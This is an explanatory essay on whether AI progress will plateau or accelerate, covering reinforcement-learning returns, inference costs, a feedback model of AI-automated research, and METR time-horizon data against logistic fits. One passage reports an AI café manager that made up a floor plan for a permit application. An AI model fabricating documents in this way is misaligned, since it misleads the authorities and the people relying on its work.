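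Ord also thinks the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of performance on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord combined this with other estimates and concluded that a gain like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more reinforcement learning.

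In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that the evidence for this is weak because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contained few points. Epoch AI also cites experiments in which a better training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If the same improvement held for the largest models, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to about 100. However, those experiments used much less compute, so they show that the slope can change but don't establish its value at the frontier.

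Nesov raised a more basic doubt, that reinforcement learning might mostly make a model better at using abilities it already has. He cited a study that gave models several attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. More training did not push the crossing point higher, which suggests that the original model sets an upper limit. However, the training runs were short, and the study did not test whether much longer training creates new abilities, as it did in AlphaZero. Nesov expected developers to know whether it does by 2028.

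### Longer inference

A model can also perform better by using more compute each time it answers. Ord found that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from this, with answers about 30 times longer in one example. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but longer inference adds to the cost of every use. Ord concluded that once reinforcement learning reaches its practical limit, developers may have lost an effective way to turn more compute into more intelligence, because longer inference only gives a model more time to answer.

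Epoch AI agrees about the recurring cost but thinks it falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, one model needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and another needed 5 million that December. After adjusting for the price of each token, the cost fell to about a third. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September 2026, it estimated that AI prices were falling by a factor of 13 each year. These savings make existing abilities cheaper to use, but a new ability may still be very expensive when it first appears.

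In January, Wiblin argued that AI was on the way to costing more than human workers. He has since changed his mind, citing a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tests in which AI cost about 3% as much as a person, even as the tasks became longer. Developers could therefore spend about 30 times more on an important task before a human became cheaper. This room to increase spending is another source of progress that can be used only once. Spending that much widely would also require enough chips, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens is growing 3–4 times a year while demand grows about 10 times.

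### Ord's forecast and the results of 2026

In February 2026 a reader asked Ord where AI stood on the current S-curve and whether steady progress through the year would be evidence of a new one. Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought reinforcement learning could still grow tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. New chips were also arriving, and developers could keep improving test results by paying for longer inference.

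The slight slowdown did not appear at Anthropic, where METR's October estimate pointed to faster progress. Ord's main forecast starts in 2027, so results from 2026 cannot refute it. He expected scaling to become about half as important to progress, but he did not predict that progress would stop, and he allowed that new methods could produce a series of stacked S-curves.

A halt in spending growth would not produce a plateau by itself. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year. Algorithms might improve more slowly, though, once researchers had less new compute for experiments.

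### Acceleration or slowdown by about 2030

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, listed the drivers of AI progress as larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer inference and better tools for agents. He expected them to continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032, but they require money and research staff to grow exponentially. Companies that earn $50–100 billion a year in profit can afford a $10 billion training run, though they could not afford a few more increases of the same size. Todd concluded that by about 2030 either AI will become good enough to trigger an acceleration or progress will slow markedly. He called this a simplification and allowed for mixed outcomes.

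In one such outcome, AI earns enough to keep investment growing but doesn't automate much of its own research. Wiblin thinks the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current trends last another couple of years. Growth might then slow gradually as chip production became the main limit. Todd's argument supports the claim that inputs cannot keep growing at the present rate better than it supports the claim that only two futures are possible.

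Even a marked slowdown would leave the date of advanced AI very uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

### The argument that the method has limits

Some critics expect a plateau for reasons unrelated to budgets. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text cannot give a system a good model of the physical world. As a reader of Nesov's essay summarises LeCun's argument, people and animals learn from large amounts of sensory data before they learn any language. Text is easier to predict than video, because a model chooses the next token from perhaps 65,000 options, while a video frame has vastly more possible values. LeCun wants systems that predict an abstract description of what happens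 next rather than every pixel.

LeCun has also argued that errors build up in long answers. If each step has an independent chance e of a fatal mistake, the chance of completing n steps is (1 - e)^n. A model with a 1% error rate completes 100 steps 37% of the time, while one with a 0.1% error rate does so 90% of the time. This makes long tasks harder but doesn't set a fixed limit on their length, because training can lower the error rate and agents can find and correct some of their mistakes.

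Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. In his early experiments, a network learned to copy even numbers written in binary and then failed on odd ones, although the rule was the same. He has long recommended combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

Several results count against strong versions of these arguments. LeCun said in 2022 that no text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within a year GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. Wiblin reports that AI agents became useful for substantial programming projects around the end of 2025, which he credits to more scaling and reinforcement learning. This happened without visible progress on world models or continual learning (learning from experience after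 deployment), both of which critics had called necessary. Coding agents run and check programs, so their success partly fits the combination that Marcus recommends. That combination does not explain a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points without using mathematical software.

However, the proof relied on known techniques, and mathematics and programming provide clear feedback for training. The critics' case has held up better on less orderly work. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models in Wiblin's July review made about $10,000, while the test's creators thought a good human player could make over $60,000. An AI manager at a real café in Stockholm made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. On a test built around a month of office work, the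 leading model met every requirement in about 3% of tasks.

These failures could reflect a limit in the method or a lack of training on such work. Wiblin notes that models have improved at these tasks too, and that no existing test shows whether the gap between these and well-defined tasks is closing. If reinforcement learning on code and mathematics also improves planning and judgement, the gap should narrow as training grows. Otherwise, developers will need new training methods, or tasks with better feedback, to make comparable gains in the rest of the economy.

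## The view that AI-run research will speed growth up

Much of AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments with measurable results, the kind of work that current systems do best. If AI systems come to do all of it, software could improve faster even while budgets and chip supply grow more slowly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) use the term "software intelligence explosion" to mean that progress would accelerate even if the stock of chips stopped growing on the day AI could do every task in AI software research. "Software" here covers algorithms, training methods, data and the tools that developers build around a model.

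The assumption that the stock of chips stays fixed is meant to test whether software progress alone can accelerate. If it can, a feedback loop in AI would not have to wait for new chip designs and factories, as sceptics often argue it would. Hardware would in fact keep growing, which would make an acceleration more likely than it is under this assumption.

### From one trained model to a large research staff

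Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company can reuse its training chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

The number of copies a developer can run rises with training compute because the best model size grows more slowly than that compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with Z times as much training compute should make the model only √Z times larger. Each copy then needs √Z times as much compute to run, so Z times as many chips can run √Z times as many copies. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore gives ten times as many copies.

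By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research worldwide, and most of them do not work on frontier models. But the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this gap in speed to shrink quickly, because they estimate that software efficiency already doubles about every six months. They roughly estimate that the extra researchers could cut the doubling time to a month or two.

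That would be a single jump in speed. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement added more research capacity than was needed to offset the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

### The feedback model

Economists who study research often use an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(-β)

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only 1.52 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries become harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts growth by 29% when the staff stays the same.

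With human researchers, R depends on hiring. With AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. If R rises in proportion to A, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(-β) = A^(λ-β)

Growth accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. It slows if r is below 1 and is exponential if r is exactly 1.

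If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each time A doubles, the larger research staff multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and harder discoveries multiply it by 0.71, so the growth rate rises by about 7%. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75. Harder discoveries then multiply the growth rate by 0.57, so it falls by about 13% with each doubling.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| Total gain in A | Growth rate, r = 1.2 | Time taken, r = 1.2 | Growth rate, r = 0.75 | Time taken, r = 0.75 |
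|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.07 | 1 month | 0.87 | 1 month |
| 32x | 1.41 | 4.4 months | 0.50 | 6.7 months |
| 1,024x | 2.0 | 7.5 months | 0.25 | 20 months |
| about 1 million x | 4.0 | 11 months | 0.06 | 8.4 years |

Growth rates are relative to the starting rate. For r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 15 months. For r = 0.75, growth slows but efficiency has no ceiling. A thousandfold gain still takes only 20 months, compared with five years at one doubling every six months. Progress in this model could therefore be very fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson think that software alone might match the present overall pace of AI progress for a year or so, even without an explosion.

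How quickly growth accelerates depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the growth rate rises only 3.5% with each doubling. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding parallel agents brings steeply diminishing returns on hard problems, which implies a low λ for AI researchers. If β stays the same, a lower λ also lowers r.

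### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from past trends without knowing λ and β. Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if additional research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Researchers therefore have to measure how fast both software and the effort behind it have grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson report its median estimate of r as 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. They also made a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems had improved by about 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States had grown by about 7% a year, which gives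 an r of about 4.

The estimates measure how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a company can run them. In image recognition, the two improved at almost the same pace, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Eth and Davidson also argued that the estimates leave out gains from better prompting and tools, as well as abilities that earlier systems lacked. Accounting for each omission might double r. Their best guess for r was between about 1 and 4 if hardware keeps growing.

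In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI tested two measures of effort, the first of which was the number of published papers. Using that measure, their central estimates of r were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. The uncertainty was large, with estimates ranging from below 1 to above it.

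They then used OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7 times a year, staff 2.3 times and software efficiency, by their estimate, 3 times. The logarithmic growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending and weighted the inputs accordingly:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

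This is just below the threshold, and the result depends heavily on the estimate of 3 times a year. Epoch AI thinks its newer estimate of about tenfold a year should raise r several-fold, but in the formula above it roughly doubles r, to 2.0. The tenfold figure also includes recent gains from reasoning training, and software may have improved more slowly before those gains. If so, combining the recent rate with older data on effort would make r too high.

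The measure of effort also has an error in the other direction, because it omits work done elsewhere that OpenAI benefits from, especially at universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including that work would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. Ideas also spread between fields. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use a kind of shortcut between layers that owes much to image recognition research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work that led to them.

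Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation applies to an explosion at all. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. It also treats smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. A company with a limitless supply of GPT-2 copies would probably discover very little, while a modest increase in intelligence might help far more than a larger staff. Nobody has good data on this, so the true value of r could be higher or lower.

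### Experiments need chips

All these estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly, so they are subject to Carl Shulman's caution that some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from hardware.

Ho and Whitfill quantify the problem using a standard economic formula in which research effort is L^(1/3) × K^(2/3), where L is labour and K is compute for experiments. If K cannot grow, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. An explosion then requires r/3, rather than r, to exceed 1. Their estimate of 0.96 falls to 0.32, and the 2.0 that follows from tenfold progress falls to 0.67. Efficiency would need to have improved more than thirtyfold a year to pass the threshold, which is high but still within Epoch AI's 80% interval.

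The penalty depends on compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put between 59% and 75%. An explosion requires an r of at least 2.4 at the lower share and at least 4 at the higher one. In a stricter version of the model, labour can replace compute only up to a point. Beyond that, progress depends on the number of chips, and no value of r can produce an explosion.

Eth and Davidson accepted that fixed hardware would reduce r, but only halved their estimate, from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They think a large staff of AI researchers could get more out of each experiment, for instance by finding bugs before it starts, stopping it once the result is clear and comparing it with everything already known. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If researchers learned to train a system as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop, each could run experiments of that kind without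 a data centre. They could also concentrate on prompting, tools and short training stages, which need little computation.

Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will perform is easier than discovering which new method will work best. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Other methods may work only at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have achieved little with a model as weak as GPT-2.

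Reducing the compute used per experiment helps less if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training run. Suppose that only experiments with at least 1% of that run's compute are informative. A company that sets aside as much compute for experiments as for the run itself can then do at most 100 of them. Better software could make each experiment achieve more, but it wouldn't raise this limit, because it doesn't change how many operations the chips can perform.

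The historical evidence is mixed. Compute has grown far faster than the number of researchers since 2012, and both remain valuable, which counts against the idea that research needs a fixed ratio of chips to people. But the largest runs have grown along with total compute, so the number of large experiments a company can run has probably changed much less. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this more directly by giving researchers different compute budgets at random and comparing how much they discover. A test at the frontier would cost as much as a frontier training run, though, so few organisations could carry it out.

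Observations inside AI companies have the same problem. Mowshowitz reports that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but critics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* reply that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster. Naam separately estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

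### The time needed for training

Even with enough chips for experiments, a company has to train each new generation of models, and a frontier training run can last several months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes two months, ten generations take 20 months, no matter how large each improvement is. Growth can still accelerate if each generation brings a larger gain than the one before.

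Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In their example, researchers make training 30 times more efficient. The company uses a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. If it could do this with every generation, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and all the runs together would take no more than 90 days, however many generations followed.

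Only part of each gain goes into better models, and that part may be too small for progress to keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they call this an open question.

### Innovations that pay only at large scale

Estimates of r based on past trends may also be too high if some of the past efficiency gains depended on scale. A scale-dependent innovation saves a larger factor of compute in larger training runs, so it can seem to improve every year just because the runs are growing. With a fixed stock of chips, those later gains would not appear.

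Davidson accepted the objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) but argued that the effect is probably small. His argument depends on how AI companies measure progress. He says all the specific numbers in the article are made up for illustration.

In one example, a new model design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Researchers discover it when the largest runs use 10^22 FLOP, and the company then scales up to 10^25. Anyone who compares the two designs at that scale will credit the new one with a fourfold gain, although much of the gain came from the thousandfold increase in compute.

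Davidson thinks companies make comparisons over much shorter periods. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The company would measure a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To find the gain at fixed compute, it would test the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

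The difference stays small because the company updates its baseline. In 2027 it would compare new models with the methods of 2026. If a 2026 innovation works better in a larger run, the company would count the improvement as a gain from compute rather than algorithms. Comparing every few months would reduce the error further, since training runs would grow less between comparisons.

A small error can still matter when r is close to 1. Because r depends on growth rates, the correction is the ratio of the logarithms, ln 2.5 / ln 3.3, or about 0.77. An estimate of 2.0 would fall to 1.5 and stay above 1, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. The numbers are invented, so the actual correction could be larger or smaller. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to calculate it.

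His reply also covers only the companies' own measurements, and he is guessing how they make them. Published estimates of r use data from many years, during which compute grew by orders of magnitude. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which draws on experiments with older and newer methods, efficiency doubles about every 7 months, but only about every 13 months when compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. A correction of that size would cut r almost in half.

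Scale-dependence could instead make an explosion more likely, according to the same notes. Each increase in compute may make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, and researchers need time to explore them. If companies had scaled up to 10^32 FLOP just before AI took over the research, the AI might find many innovations that nobody could have used at 10^27 FLOP. Past progress at a fixed scale would then be a poor guide to what remained to be found.

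Better data may also matter more than better algorithms. AI researchers might speed up progress by building better tasks for reinforcement learning, even without more chips, although improvements in data could also depend on scale. Epoch AI's analysis leans against an explosion because of the compute bottleneck, but its author still gives about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude within a year. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if society does not prevent it.

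### A later and higher S-curve

Software running on a fixed set of chips can improve only up to a limit, although the formula has it reaching infinity. As software approached that limit, the returns to research would fall from above 1 towards 0, and the acceleration would become an S-curve.

The percentage growth rate would begin to fall well before the inflection point. If λ stays at 0.6 while discoveries become harder and β rises, the growth rate peaks when β reaches 0.6, where r is 1. The absolute gain per month equals A times the growth rate, so it changes in proportion to A^(1+λ-β) and keeps rising until β reaches 1.6, where r is about 0.38.

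Nobody knows how much software could improve before that happens. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect developers to train the first fully automated AI researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain has used by adulthood. If so, software could improve a lot just by matching the efficiency of human learning. The earlier AI takes over the research, the more room for improvement remains and the more likely it is that r is still above 1.

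Even a large reserve of possible software improvements could run out quickly. At r = 1.2 and a first doubling time of one month, software would improve a thousandfold in less than eight months. Once the reserve ran out, further growth would require more or better chips. AI could speed up chip research too. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending on AI chips between 2006 and 2022 led to about five halvings in the cost of computing power, though he thought the figure might be somewhat too high. Chip production would still depend on factories and electricity supply, which companies cannot expand as fast as they can copy software.

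## Whether capability data can show an S-curve

The three views predict different futures for the same quantity, so data on past models might already favour one of them. Forecasters most often use the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike accuracy on a test, a time horizon can keep rising as long as there are longer tasks to try.

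### How METR measures time horizons

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest more than eight hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

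p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's success depends on task length, not how capability grows over time.

A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, not on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

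In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the results and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
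| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The growth rate depends heavily on the start date.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
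|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

If progress were a steady exponential, the estimated doubling time would not depend on the start date, apart from noise. If it followed a single logistic curve, later start dates would give longer doubling times, because the percentage growth rate falls throughout. METR's doubling times get shorter with later start dates, which looks like an acceleration.

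The evidence for the acceleration is weaker than the table suggests. METR's original report had mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported it. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. Five months later, METR's new tasks alone cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days.

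The unit of measurement may also exaggerate the acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the trend since 2024 begins in the range where horizons are easier to lengthen.

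On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowers recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The January values for the newest models are therefore somewhat too high, but a 20% cut removes only a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the pace since 2024.

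Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data cannot rule that out.

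### A logistic curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-curve to METR's older estimates for the 15 models that had set the frontier, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The paper is by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, the Wharton School team whose forecast Scott Alexander criticised. The curve's inflection point is on 6 June 2025, so by this estimate the fastest absolute growth was already over.

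METR tried a logistic curve in its original report and placed the inflection point far in the future. It still rejects this kind of fit because it sees no slowdown in the data. When all the data points come before the inflection point, small changes in them can produce very different ceilings.

The case for the S-curve rests partly on a comparison of errors. For each curve, Ge and his co-authors averaged the squared differences between the models' predicted and measured horizons. The last column below shows the square root of that average, a typical error in minutes.

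| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but it is the only one in the table whose parameters were chosen to minimise this error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and the Wharton team fitted the three base-and-reasoning models to success rates on individual tasks. The team calls the comparison unfair for this reason. It also notes that its curves have more parameters than METR's and that every curve was tested only on the data used to fit it.

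When errors are measured in minutes, the sum of their squares depends almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes in these data, so missing it by 10% adds about 300 to the sum. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, so missing it by 100% adds about 29. A curve can therefore fit well by matching the 2025 models and staying near zero for all the earlier ones. If the curve is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon instead, an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. On that scale, a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in METR's original data.

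A logistic curve's inflection point lies at half its ceiling, so the inflection date also implies a ceiling, which the text does not give. That date, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3 (94 minutes) and Grok 4 (109 minutes), so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. A logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection date that also passes near the November result gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under half a minute. This error is small in minutes, but on a logarithmic scale it is large because the estimate is off by a factor of more than ten.

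Which fit is better depends on the question. A forecast of how many hours of work the next model can do should minimize errors in minutes. Whether growth is exponential depends on growth factors, which logarithms measure directly. A fit in minutes also mostly ignores the early models, which carry most of the information about the long-run growth rate.

### Why a product of S-curves slows down

The Wharton team's second model has more theory behind it. It separates the abilities of a base model from the gains due to reasoning training:

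horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

"Base" and "reasoning" each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. The equation multiplies the two because reasoning training is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. In the fitted version, base abilities reach their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning abilities on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

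The team also proves a theorem about any number of technologies combined in this way. It considers the product

f(x) = σ(x - α) × σ(x - 2α) × ... × σ(x - kα)

where x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, k is the number of technologies and α is the time between their inflection points (at least 2 in these units). Before its inflection point, each factor grows almost exponentially. Afterwards it is close to its ceiling and adds little. The growth rate of the product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so it roughly equals the number of technologies that have not yet reached their inflection points.

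Suppose there are four technologies and each, while it is still growing, doubles its contribution every year.

| Technologies past their inflection point | Growth of the product per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16x | 3 months |
| 1 | 8x | 4 months |
| 2 | 4x | 6 months |
| 3 | 2x | 12 months |
| 4 | almost none | – |

The total keeps rising until the last technology matures, but its growth rate falls at every step unless new technologies arrive, as new engines did for the airspeed record.

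METR's doubling times have instead shortened, from 196 days over the whole period to 89 since 2024. The theorem does not allow this, because it assumes that all technologies grow from the beginning. The fitted model does, because of the "1 +" in its formula. Reasoning has almost no effect on the product while its contribution is much smaller than 1, then raises the growth rate as it becomes important. A single new technology should therefore produce an acceleration followed by a slowdown. The team concludes that growth will end without another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect one.

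### Results after the forecast

METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, almost two months before the date of the Wharton preprint. The model is not among the 15 in the fit, and its estimate is well above the implied ceiling of about 200 minutes. The estimate's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so at that point the excess could have been noise.

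The result for Claude Opus 4.6 made that explanation much harder to accept. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling, and even the low end of its interval, five hours, is above the ceiling. Some of the difference comes from the larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rose by the same proportion, it would be just over five hours, still less than half the estimate. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

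METR's original exponential was also too low. A time horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, doubling every 196 days, would reach a little over six hours by July 2026. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 12 times the ceiling implied by the single logistic curve.

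These results refute that particular curve but not S-curves in general, because anyone can fit a new logistic curve that includes the new models and get a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. The Wharton team had presented its work as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not as a rigorous forecast, and also considered continued exponential growth plausible.

The two-part model was also poor at predicting the progress of base models, which it expected to level off after 2024. The best evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining perplexity, which the company reports as a logarithm. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, almost three years later. At the end of 2025, these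 numbers would have given a forecaster good reason to believe in a plateau.

Then perplexity started falling again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI reports that it fell much faster in 2026. OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. After upgrading to a model at about 0.76, it began to get answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Ord suspects the shape of the record is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes its evaluation set is small. If the record is accurate, perplexity stayed flat for nearly three years because work on pretraining paused, not because pretraining had reached its limit.

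### How little a distant ceiling shows

Even perfect measurements would reveal an S-curve late. If a curve doubles every 4 months when it is far below its ceiling, its growth is only 10% slower at 10% of the ceiling, so its doubling time becomes 4.4 months. The table continues the calculation.

| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
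| 1% | 4.04 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 20% | 5 months | 8 months |
| 33% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 0 |

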